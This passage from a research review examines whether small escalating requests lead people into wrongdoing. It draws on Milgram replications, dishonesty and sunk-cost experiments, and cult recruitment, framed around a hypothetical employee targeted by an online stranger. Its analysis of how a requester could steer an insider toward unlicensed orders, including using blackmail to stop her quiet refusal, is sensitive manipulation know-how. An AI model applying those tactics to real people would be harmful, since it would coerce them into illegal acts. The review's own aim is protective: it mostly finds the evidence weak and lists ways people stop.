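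A request to stop differs in kind from a louder scream, and it gave the teachers a break in the sequence that the small increments did not. A recruiter who hoped to lead Ruth from vague customs forms to false ones would therefore have to worry less about the size of each step than about anyone who might object, such as a colleague, an auditor or the customer.

### Stopping at 150 volts

Ethics committees will not let psychologists repeat Milgram's full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) therefore ended each session once it was clear whether the participant would go on after 150 volts. He relied on one of Milgram's later versions, in which 33 of 40 people (82.5%) had gone past 150 volts and 26 of those 33 (79%) had then reached the end. In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 (70%) were ready to go on, and a gap that wide from Milgram's result would arise by chance about three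 times in ten. When a second teacher, who worked for Burger, refused to continue, 19 of 30 participants still went on.

Writers often misstate the numbers behind this shortcut. Thirty-three people got past the tenth switch, but Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders* quotes a sentence that is easily misread as saying that 33 of 40 people who pressed that switch went on to press all the others. If 79% of Burger's 28 had also gone on to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have reached it, but this assumes that people who pass 150 volts are the same sort of people in 2006 as in 1962.

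Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Doliński and their colleagues at SWPS University in Poland have since run a series of these shortened experiments. In the best known, described by Smith (2017) in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, 90% of 80 people pressed all ten switches. In another, which Grzyb and Doliński reported in 2017, 35 of 40 did. Half of those 40 expected to swap places with the learner afterwards, which would let him take revenge. This made little difference, as 18 of 20 obeyed with the threat and 17 of 20 without it. Of the 35 who finished, only four needed the experimenter's first prod, and none needed a stronger one.

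These rates are higher than Burger's, but the Polish procedure was also easier on the teacher. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) used a procedure without the learner's demand to be let out, which comes with the last switch in Burger's version and was the cue Packer had found decisive. Without it, the tenth switch was just one more small step, so nobody can use Milgram's 79% to estimate how many of these participants would have gone to 450 volts.

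### One serious shock

None of these experiments tests Gilbert's argument, because every participant went through the same escalating series and no control group heard only the large request.

Dolinski and Grzyb (2016), in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*, tested whether the earlier steps prepare people to give a stronger shock. Some participants pressed the ten switches in order as the learner made mistakes. The experimenter told the others to press the tenth switch, for 150 volts, straight away. If the earlier steps had been preparing people for it, many more of the second group should have refused. The difference in obedience between the groups was not statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) ran two more studies, reported in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, and again did not find the effect that Gilbert had predicted.

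This is the most direct experimental evidence on the strong version of the claim, and it goes against it. How strongly depends on how large an effect the tests could have detected. Published experiments from this laboratory have typically had between 20 and 40 people in each condition. If 36 of 40 people obeyed in the graded group, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test only if 28 or fewer of 40 obeyed in the abrupt group, so the steps could add 15 percentage points undetected. If the steps instead raised obedience by a factor of 1.47, as in the pooled foot-in-the-door experiments, about 61% would obey the abrupt order. An experiment with 40 people per group would detect that difference about four times in five, and one with 20 per group about half the time.

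The other limitation is the voltage. A scientist's instruction may be enough to make most people give 150 volts, especially when nobody has asked them to stop, in which case earlier steps would add little. The steps might still matter at 450 volts, since fewer people would presumably give that shock if the experimenter started with it. Testing this would mean ordering people to give a shock they believed might kill, which no ethics committee would allow.

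Milgram had already run something close to the reverse experiment, described in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974). Forty people sat at the same 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps, but the experimenter let them choose the level of shock each time. Thirty-eight never went beyond 150 volts, and one went up to the last switch. So small steps alone don't lead most people to keep raising the shock, and the Polish experiments suggest that at 150 volts they add little to the effect of an order.

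Despite their own result, Grzyb and Doliński wrote in 2017 that Gilbert's idea helps explain the growth of totalitarian movements. In their example, the Nazis first encouraged people to paint a Star of David on a Jewish shop window, then to throw a stone through it, and finally to take part in murder. This may well describe how some perpetrators came to kill, but like Ruth's story, it lacks a comparison with people who were ordered to kill from the start.

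### What else kept people pressing

If the increments explain little, something else must explain the obedience. Milgram's own explanation was an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. Several of the eight influences that Haslam and colleagues identified fit this account. Participants were more likely to give the maximum shock when the experimenter was more directive, more legitimate and more consistent. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth of participants gave the maximum shock.

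The Psychologist reports that in Burger's replication too, participants' sense of responsibility played a key part in whether they went on, according to his later analysis of what they said. Those who voiced more concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to give the 150-volt shock. The experimenter told anyone who asked that he was responsible for any harm. Nobody can promise Ruth the same, because her login will be on the order.

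The prods are a problem for the agentic account because only the fourth is plainly an order, and according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, it always led people to refuse. The article defends Milgram's account by arguing that a polite request from a professor can sound like a command, and that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test, since it now fits both obedience to polite requests and refusal of orders.

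Fear of confronting the experimenter may explain more. In work by Künstler (2024) that the article cites, an average of 11% of people went to the end in versions of the experiment where they could stop without a confrontation, compared with 55% in versions that required one. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, propose a similar conflict, in which the participant wants to hurt neither the learner nor the experimenter. They varied the participant's distance from each, and the press report in Medical Xpress (2024) links a physically close authority to greater obedience.

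The distinction matters a good deal for requests that arrive on a screen. Ruth can turn down her stranger by not replying, so her position resembles the versions with 11% more than those with 55%. Even the people who could stop that easily, though, had come to a university laboratory to take part in a professor's research, and her stranger has no such standing. (Callers who claim to be police officers borrow some, and robots have stood in for the experimenter; fraud cases and studies of machine requesters deal with these.)

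The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam see participants as less passive. They argue that participants are "engaged followers", who go on because they identify with science and think the research worthwhile. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged the experiment with professional actors immersed in their roles, found that those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks, though only 14 actors took part. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a shortened experiment by telling some participants that the work was marketing research and by moving some sessions off campus. Neither change made a significant difference. This weakens the claim that devotion to science drives people, but participants could still have identified with the person running the session or felt bound because they had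 accepted his money.

Another possibility is that many participants didn't believe the shocks were real. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reports that when asked afterwards, 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, while about 14% had thought he probably or certainly was not. The rest had some doubts or were unsure. His separate figures for people who obeyed and people who refused imply that about 37% of the full believers went to the end, compared with about 64% of those who thought the shocks were fake. Some people who obeyed may have claimed doubts later to excuse themselves, so the real gap could be smaller. Even at face value, the figures mean that more than a third of convinced participants pressed the last switch.

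The Polish researchers screened out anyone who had heard of such studies, and none of the 40 people in the 2017 analysis said they had doubted the shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* avoids the problem by having participants give another person real shocks, with no cover story. But real shocks have to be mild and the recipient has to agree to them, so we can learn from the method about giving discomfort but little about tier 5.

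*Manufacturing Pessimism* draws on archival work suggesting that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance, and that journal editors had rejected early submissions as mere demonstrations. The article accepts that the experiments show how much a situation can influence people, but objects to treating them as a verdict on human nature. Given these adjustments, the 65% compliance rate is roughly what a skilled designer could achieve after many attempts, with complete control over the setting.

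Each teacher also took part in a single session of under an hour, so he had no chance to sleep on it or ask his wife what she thought. Ruth has weeks to do these things. Nobody checked whether a person who pressed all 30 switches was more willing to hurt people the following month, so the experiments provide no evidence about lasting change.

### Cheating that grows

In the experiments on dishonesty, participants gain by cheating, and nobody supervises them. The stakes are far lower, but some experiments compare gradual with sudden wrongdoing.

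Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, looked at how people judge somebody else's cheating. Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money in a series of jars, and they earned more when they approved high ones. In some conditions the estimates crept upwards by small amounts from round to round, and in others they jumped. Across four laboratory studies, people were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had grown gradually. The participants never made a false claim themselves, so the finding bears on Ruth's supervisor more than on Ruth. (Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an inquiry concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The inquiry concerned four other papers.)

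In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) had people solve problems over several rounds and report their own scores, so they could claim money they hadn't earned. For one group the reward for each claimed answer rose in steps, and for another it jumped to the full amount in the last round. In that round, when both groups could gain the same few dollars by cheating, the group with rising rewards cheated about twice as often. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, meaning that people find ways to justify a small wrong and then use the same justifications for a larger one.

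That is the clearest laboratory case of a gradual slide, and screening cannot explain it because the comparison covers everyone assigned to each group. Information might explain it, since people in the rising group had several profitable chances to find out that nobody checked the scores, while the other group had little reason to try before the final round. Researchers could test this cleanly by telling both groups at the start that no one will check.

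Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tested 80 adults, 25 of them in a brain scanner. Each advised a partner on how much money was in a jar, and in some blocks of trials the adviser gained when the partner overestimated. The advisers' exaggerations grew over a block only when lying benefited them. In the scanned group, activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, declined as the lies were repeated, and a larger decline from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following trial. Nobody asked the advisers to lie, and no comparison group faced a large lie first. The study therefore shows that dishonesty can grow, but not that gradual growth leads people to tell larger lies than they would have told at the outset. The advisers may simply have become more confident because no lie had consequences.

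Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, made the missing comparison between sudden and gradual corruption and found the opposite of a slippery slope. Participants played a bidding game in which they could bribe the official who awarded the prize. Some could choose severe corruption immediately, while others were first offered a minor form. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit the severe act when it was available immediately, even though the payoffs were the same on both routes. A likely reason is that people can excuse a single bad act as an exception more easily than two in a row.

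These results don't directly contradict those of Welsh and colleagues. Welsh's participants were offered growing rewards, while Köbis's were offered a fixed payoff for an act that became more serious. Ruth's case is closer to Köbis's, because the act becomes more wrong between the parcel and the unlicensed order without the stranger offering her more. In both experiments the money came from a research budget, and participants caught cheating would have suffered embarrassment at most.

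### Making up for the last act

Other psychologists have found that people sometimes follow a good or bad act with the opposite. In moral licensing, people behave less well after a good deed, as if it had earned them some leeway. In moral cleansing, also called compensation, they behave better after a bad one.

In Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), people wrote a short story about themselves using flattering words, such as "generous", neutral words or unflattering words. They could then give money to charity. On average, the flattering group gave $1.07, the neutral group $2.71 and the unflattering group $5.30. Only 46 people took part, and when Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg repeated parts of this work with larger samples in 2014, they did not find the effect.

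*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), by the same three researchers, pooled 91 comparisons with 7,397 people and reported an average effect equivalent to an r of about .15. That is almost the same size as Burger's pooled result for foot-in-the-door, but in the opposite direction, and it is no more reliable. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected the estimate for missing negative results in two ways. One method reduced it by about two fifths, and the other left no effect.

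Cornelissen, Bashshur and colleagues (2013), in *Rules or Consequences?*, offer a way to predict which tendency will prevail. In three studies, people who were thinking about the outcomes of their actions tended to balance a good act with a bad one or the reverse, while people who were thinking about rules tended to repeat what they had done before. If this holds outside the laboratory, the stranger's prospects are mixed. Someone like Ruth, who knows the licence rule and thinks in terms of it, should stay consistent. That protects her as long as she has never broken the rule, but it may work against her once she has.

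Licensing could hinder or help the requester. A woman who has just posted a stranger's parcel in her lunch break might feel that she has done enough for him and refuse the next favour. She might equally feel that her helpfulness excuses skipping one form. The experiments mostly measured whether people gave less, volunteered less or made a questionable choice in a questionnaire, and seldom whether they broke a rule when asked.

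Compensation is the greater obstacle to a requester who wants a second illegal act. If Ruth feels guilty about the first unlicensed order, she can relieve the guilt by refusing the next one or by telling her supervisor about both. She might not tell because reporting the stranger would mean reporting her own violation, rather than because her view of herself has changed.

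## Escalation of commitment

Once Ruth has released an unlicensed order, it is harder for her to stop, because she may have to admit what she did. Escalation of commitment is the more ordinary version of this problem, and management researchers have studied it mostly in business decisions. *Vicarious entrapment* gives the example of the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. The company had spent more than $6 billion by the time it gave up, and the plant never operated commercially.

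A case like this doesn't show that the early spending caused the later spending. At each stage the managers may have believed, based on the figures they had, that the remaining work would pay for itself, and newcomers with nothing invested might have agreed.

### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a financial officer at a struggling company, which had $10 million of research money for one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others learned that another officer had already chosen it. All of them saw five years of invented results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other division did the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

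Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million. The last column gives the results of a later replication.

| Who made the first choice | How it turned out | Average given in 1976 | Average given in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | $13.07 million | $8.41 million |
| The participant | Well | $9.18 million | $11.49 million |
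| Another officer | Badly | $9.43 million | $6.99 million |
| Another officer | Well | $8.35 million | $9.02 million |

In Staw's 1976 study, students who had themselves made a bad choice of division gave that division almost two thirds of the new money. The other three groups gave slightly less than half to the division funded first. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision, since a further investment might still prove them right.

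### Four explanations

Self-justification is only one possible reason for escalating. Another comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. According to the theory, each further loss hurts a little less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot will try to break even by taking risks she would otherwise refuse.

Suppose the pain of a loss and the pleasure of a gain grow with the square root of the sum. Someone with no losses would value staking $1 million for a 10% chance of getting $10 million back at 0.1 × √9 − 0.9 × √1 = −0.6, and refuse. For someone who has already lost $10 million, stopping is worth −√10 = −3.16 and the same bet is worth −(0.1 × √1 + 0.9 × √11) = −3.09, so they would take it. They would take it even if the prize were $9 million, even though the bet would then lose money on average.

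A third explanation is that people hate to waste what they have already spent, which economists call a sunk cost because no later decision can recover it. The fourth is the wish to finish a project, which grows as the end nears. The four often operate together, but each implies that different conditions should make people invest more.

| Explanation | Invest more when | Should make little difference |
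|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | They made the failing choice themselves | How much remains to be done |
| Loss framing | They are in the red and could still get back to zero | Who made the first choice |
| Sunk cost | They have already spent a lot | How close the project is to completion |
| Wish to finish | The project is nearly complete | How much they have already spent |

Investing more is sometimes sensible. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) cites an analysis by Northcraft and Wolf of situations like waiting for a late bus, where every minute of waiting brings the bus closer. An observer who knows that the bus had broken down will see the wait as irrational persistence, even though it was a reasonable gamble.

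### What happened when others repeated it

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated Staw's 1976 experiment with 400 Americans recruited online. As in the original, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, and the effect was similar in size, equivalent to an r of about .20 compared with .24. But the effect of bad news reversed. People moved money away from a failing division, and even those who had chosen it gave it less than half.

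People did not invest most after a bad choice of their own, which is the pattern that defines escalation. Those who had made the first choice themselves gave a failing division $1.4 million more than those who had not, compared with $3.6 million more in 1976, and the difference was larger when the division was successful.

The part that did replicate has a simple explanation. A participant who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it has better prospects, and may still partly believe that after five years of disappointing figures. Participants who inherit the decision would often have picked the other division. People should therefore give more to their own choice whether it did well or badly, as they did in the replication. This is the investment version of screening, and it cannot explain Staw's result, in which the extra money went mainly to failures.

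Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, found even less support for Staw's result. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants also gave more to the successful division, and it made no difference who had chosen it. They describe the effect of results as consistent with Staw's, but his students gave more to the failing division. They also left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice. If writing a justification helps tie people to a decision, the omission may have weakened the escalation effect.

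Doubts about the finding predate these replications. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which people learn that their own choice has failed, but found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds, and the rest split the money about equally.

Management researchers who pooled the earlier literature in 2012 nevertheless regarded escalation as one of the most robust and costly errors in decision-making. But most of the experiments used imaginary money, and publication bias may have inflated their results, so the evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The large recent replications of Staw are better evidence about his particular claim, but they leave open whether people escalate for one of the other three reasons.

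### Theatre tickets and an obsolete plane

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk-cost explanation on people spending their own money. They enrolled the first 60 people who came to the Ohio University Theater to buy a $15 season ticket, and randomly gave some of them a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six who had come as couples, then collected colour-coded ticket stubs at ten plays. The table shows the average number of tickets each person used.

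| Price paid | People | First five plays | Last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

For about six months, people who had paid full price used more tickets than those who had paid less. Arkes and Blumer attribute the difference to the full-price buyers' larger sunk cost, since everyone held the same ticket and faced the same choice each evening.

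The experiment is famous partly because it measured real behaviour, but its evidence is weak. In the main analysis, price had no significant effect. The gaps in the first half of the season are significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that any difference will be in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, chance would produce gaps that large about one time in thirteen. The amount people had spent also doesn't explain attendance well, because those who paid $8 went as often as those who paid $13.

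One of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires has a more serious problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, supposedly because wasting $100 felt worse than wasting $50. But when other students were told that they had won a free trip and could choose either, 44 of 86 (51%) also chose Michigan. They had spent nothing, so sunk costs cannot explain their choice. Perhaps students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though the question said they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

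In the best-known scenario, an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The plane is 90% complete when a competitor launches a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the budget. In another version, the airline has not yet started and an employee suggests spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

This difference is far too large to be chance, but the two groups weren't buying the same thing. The first could get a finished $10 million plane for the last $1 million, while the second would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran another version in which the unstarted plane cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the second group now had to spend ten times as much as the first, so neither version compares people spending the same amount to get the same plane.

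Being 90% finished is also a reason to continue, regardless of the money already spent. Later experimenters independently varied the money spent and how close the project was to completion. They found strong effects of completion and none of sunk cost, which favours the wish to finish as the explanation.

There is some evidence that people are averse to waste. Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine having cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, when they could eat only one. Of 89 people, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of its three studies. Wanting to avoid waste can also make people less willing to spend. In another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios, the owner of a printing firm could buy a bankrupt rival's excellent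 press very cheaply. People were less willing to buy it if the firm had just bought a new press, because a second purchase would have made the first look wasteful.

### With real stakes

Evidence for sunk-cost effects is less consistent when people have something to lose. Białek and colleagues cite Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who gave the same participants both imaginary scenarios and a task with actual choices. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios, but in the task the effect reversed, and a larger earlier investment made them less likely to continue. Białek and colleagues also cite Friedman and colleagues (2007), who looked for the fallacy in an experiment and had difficulty finding it.

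Other researchers have also found the sunk cost effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked for a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a better one at no cost, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to value things more once they own them, so roughly 15% of people may have kept the ticket because they had worked for it. Augenblick (2016) reported the sunk-cost fallacy in online penny auctions, where people pay a fee for each bid.

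These results are compatible if sunk costs have a modest effect on a minority of people and questionnaires exaggerate the size of that minority. Questionnaire respondents lose nothing by wasting imaginary millions, whereas people who lose real money have a reason to calculate. They also have less to spend next time, which could produce a reversal like the one in Negrini and colleagues' task.

### The dollar auction

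Escalation can also happen without any error about sunk costs. Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) described an auction for a dollar bill. The highest bidder pays the bid and wins the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) works through the turning point. Player A has bid 95 cents and player B has bid $1. If A stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice from the other side, and the comparison never changes in A's or B's favour however high the bidding goes:

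| Own last bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping | Result of bidding 5 cents more than the rival and winning | Gain from the extra bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 | $0.90 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 | $0.90 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 | $0.90 |
| $4.95 | $5.00 | −$4.95 | −$4.05 | $0.90 |

The rival may bid again, though. If that happens, A has spent another 10 cents and wins nothing unless she keeps bidding. If p is the chance that the rival gives up now, bidding is worthwhile when 90p is greater than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is more than 10%. Her earlier bids don't affect this calculation, so a player who ignores sunk costs, as economists recommend, should still raise her bid at $5 if she thinks her rival has a one-in-nine chance of quitting. Both players can reason like this until they have lost far more than the dollar was worth.

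Shubik and his colleagues ran the auction at parties. He recommended a large crowd in high spirits, so that nobody would start calculating until there had been at least two bids. The dollar could then sell for considerably more than a dollar, and total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. If payments totaled $4.05, the winner might have bid $2.05 and the loser $2.00, losing $1.05 and $2.00 respectively. The economist John Kay mentions reports of more than $200.

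People retell the dollar auctions that got out of hand more often than those that stopped at 40 cents. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) analysed how perfectly rational players would bid. They showed that, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, the auctioneer could not expect to collect more than the prize's value on average, because players who foresaw an average loss would never make a first bid. Individual auctions can still run well past a dollar. Where auctioneers regularly make a profit, as Shubik did, the players must have misjudged something, probably before their first bid.

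### Does it carry over to requests?

Arkes and Blumer concluded that the sunk-cost effect is different from foot-in-the-door, partly because a sunk-cost decision usually involves no requester. They also doubted that people continue a bad investment because they have come to see themselves as the sort of person who does so. They thought the low-ball was even less like the sunk-cost effect, since the buyer has only agreed to the purchase and has no money to forfeit.

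Some features of escalation could still arise in a request sequence. Ruth may feel responsible, for example, because she chose to post the parcel. But she has a way out that Staw's students lacked. If the favours turn out to have been a mistake, she can decide that the stranger who asked for them deceived her, which makes it easier to stop without admitting to a bad decision.

Another is a loss that can still be recovered. Staw (1981) argued in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that the cycle starts because people can often recoup a loss by committing more. Ruth's lunch hour is gone whether or not she releases the order, so an ordinary series of favours gives her nothing to recoup. She would have something to recoup if she had paid £60 in postage and the stranger promised to refund it after the next parcel. Victims of fraud who send more money to recover their losses are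 in that position, and the requester controls what they hear about their chances. Staw's students saw the real figures for both divisions, and in the replications seeing them was enough to make people move money to the better one.

The third is the lack of a stopping rule. A request sequence, like the dollar auction, has no announced end, so Ruth doesn't know which favour will be the last. Unlike a bidder, she loses nothing by declining if the earlier steps were harmless.

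After she releases the first illegal order, confessing would bring a certain loss, while releasing another and hoping that nobody notices might bring none. According to Arkes and Blumer's reading of prospect theory, people find a certain loss particularly hard to accept and will take a long shot to avoid it. But she could also quietly refuse the next order without confessing. To prevent that, the stranger has to blackmail her by threatening to expose her, which works whether or not she escalates of her own accord.

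There is some evidence that other people's investments matter too. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had gone to trouble over it. In the preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more in a task after a partner had put effort into it, and when they thought the partner could see their decision. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) report three experiments with 3,888 people, in which decision makers who stuck to a failing course were trusted more. Someone who quits may therefore lose a reputation for reliability as well as the investment. A stranger who has visibly taken trouble for Ruth could use both that effort and her concern for her reputation to keep her going, although persisting harmed nobody in these experiments.

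No experiment in this literature tests whether people will go from a lawful act to an unlawful one. A manager who spends a third million on a bad warehouse system is doing more of the same thing with the same authority. The real-stakes studies involve tickets, lotteries and small sums, so they fall in tier 1 or 2. They offer little support for the idea that a large sunk cost could bring Ruth to tier 4, and none that a small one could.

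### What makes people quit

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (2017), in which participants decided in advance to stop and think at a particular critical moment. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, this made people less likely to stick to a failing course after receiving new information. Ruth could easily make such a plan, for instance by resolving to talk to a colleague before doing anything for the stranger that involves the company's systems.

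People also escalated more when researchers presented continuing as taking action and withdrawing as doing nothing than when they reversed the labels (d = 0.37, or an r of about .18, across four experiments). Bad news seems to make people want to do something, and reporting a suspicious request gives them something to do other than continue.

Other remedies have held up less well. An influential 1992 comparison recommended making people accountable for how they reach decisions, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 study that failed to reproduce the benefit, even after the researchers strengthened the accountability. If people escalate to justify themselves, handing the decision to somebody new should help. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 test of this with mixed results, which is unsurprising because the effect of responsibility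 on commitment to failing projects is itself uncertain.

Arkes and Blumer found that students who had learned about sunk costs in economics courses answered the ski-trip question no differently from others. About a third of each group chose the more expensive trip. Since people chose that trip as often when it was free, the question is a poor test of whether the courses helped. Białek and colleagues also found no link between escalation and skill with numbers or a reflective style of thinking, but their participants showed almost no escalation.

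Experience may teach managers to avoid escalation, even though courses do not. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguished between having persisted too long with a bad project and having abandoned a good one too early. The two mistakes affected later decisions differently, and having persisted too long could make managers less likely to escalate the next time.

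## Recruitment into demanding groups

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed recruits to one religious commune and found that most had left within two years. Somebody who gives up a career to live in such a group has invested far more than any participant in the sunk-cost experiments, so if past investment held people as firmly as the theory of escalation suggests, few members would ever leave.

Counts of this kind are also relevant to the step-by-step claim, because demanding groups often start with a small request, such as a conversation or a weekend away, and end with a tier 3 sacrifice.

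### Weekends with the Unification Church

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Korea, and it spread to the West. Its members, popularly known as Moonies, believed he was the Messiah. They included graduates who gave up good prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street, and who were ready to marry someone they had never met. Newspapers and worried parents concluded that the church brainwashed them. The church's recruiters worked in stages, inviting people to a local centre, then to a residential workshop, then to longer ones.

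In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a member asked her to study the movement because he thought other researchers relied on the press and on people who had left angry. She took about two years to settle her terms, which included independent funding and a list of all British members for random sampling. She also tracked more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. *The Making of a Moonie* (Barker, 1984) reports that 90% of them did not join, and most who did left within two years. The Spectator's (1984) review of the book puts the share who were still full-time members two years later at 4%.

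The psychiatrist Marc Galanter made a similar study of 104 potential converts in the United States. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he followed them through a 21-day series of workshops and tested them at several points.

| Stage | London, 1979 (Barker) | United States (Galanter) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 100% (over 1,000 people) | 100% (104 people) |
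| Went on to further workshops | – | 29% |
| Joined | 10% | 9% |
| Still a full-time member two years later | 4% | – |

The two joining rates are close, though perhaps partly by chance. Galanter's 9% was nine people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

If each yes made the next one easier, the share of people agreeing should have risen from stage to stage. In Galanter's group, 29% went on after the first weekend, and about 30% of those eventually joined. In London, about 40% of those who joined stayed for two years. Each stage also asked for more than the one before, which may have offset the effect of the earlier steps. Even so, most people dropped out at each of these stages, whereas nearly everyone who pressed one switch on Milgram's shock generator pressed the next.

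According to The Spectator, the recruiters never left guests alone and showered them with flattering attention, and one in Liverpool once told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Even with this effort, these full-time, face-to-face recruiters needed about 25 workshop guests for each member who stayed two years. The guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with a religious group, so the proportion of people approached who became lasting members must have been much lower. If, hypothetically, one in fifty people approached had agreed to attend a workshop, fewer than one in 1,000 would have become lasting members.

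A movement that doesn't mind who joins might still be very pleased to gain forty full-time workers from a thousand guests. Recruiters who pay strangers online for single acts of sabotage don't even need those recruits to stay.

### Why successes look more common than they are

Outsiders greatly overestimated the church's success. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners contacted the station, and the chair of a group opposed to the church protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been nearly right, because turnover was so high that hundreds could join while the membership stayed small. Students in British Columbia told Barker that the province had hundreds of Moonies, but after a couple of days of searching she found that there were only four.

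The church's opponents made the same mistake about their own methods. From the mid-1970s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. If 60 of every 100 recruits leave within two years anyway, as the London figures imply, a deprogrammer who seized 100 new recruits could count 60 lasting successes without having changed anybody's mind. Barker says that many recruits who had been through deprogramming went back more fanatical than before, as one would expect from reactance.

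Members' own stories are not a reliable substitute for counting. In her review *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker notes that people's accounts of their conversion become more selective over time, and that former members who had been deprogrammed condemned their movement more than those who left unaided. Someone who remembers being drawn in one small step at a time may be right, but has probably forgotten the steps that did not lead to deeper involvement.

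The review also covers Jonestown, the People's Temple settlement in Guyana where Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died in November 1978, most of them by cyanide. They had rehearsed the suicide several times, and the rehearsals and deaths resemble a request sequence that ended in tier 5, but nobody can say how many of the adults complied willingly. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, adults squirted poison into babies' mouths, and gunmen shot several people who tried to flee. By then the group also consisted largely of people who had followed Jones to a jungle in another country, and anyone inclined to leave earlier had already had the chance.

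### Who joined

Barker concluded that people could resist the church's techniques, that the effects could be reversed, and that mind control could not explain the church's membership. Her figures strongly support these conclusions, but they don't show that the workshops had no effect. The two accounts below fit her figures equally well.

If 100 of every 1,000 workshop guests join the church, there are two possible explanations. On the screening account, those 100 were already looking for a religious community and would have joined if somebody had given them a booklet and an address. On the persuasion account, none of the 1,000 would have joined from a booklet, and the weekend persuaded 100 of them. A randomised trial could test this by inviting half of the applicants to the workshop and sending the rest only the booklet. With 500 people in each group, 50 would join from each on the screening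 account, against 50 and none if the workshop persuaded everyone who joined. A trial of that size would also have about an 85% chance of detecting the difference if the workshop only doubled the joining rate from 5% to 10%. The church had enough guests in a single year for such a trial, but it had no reason to run one.

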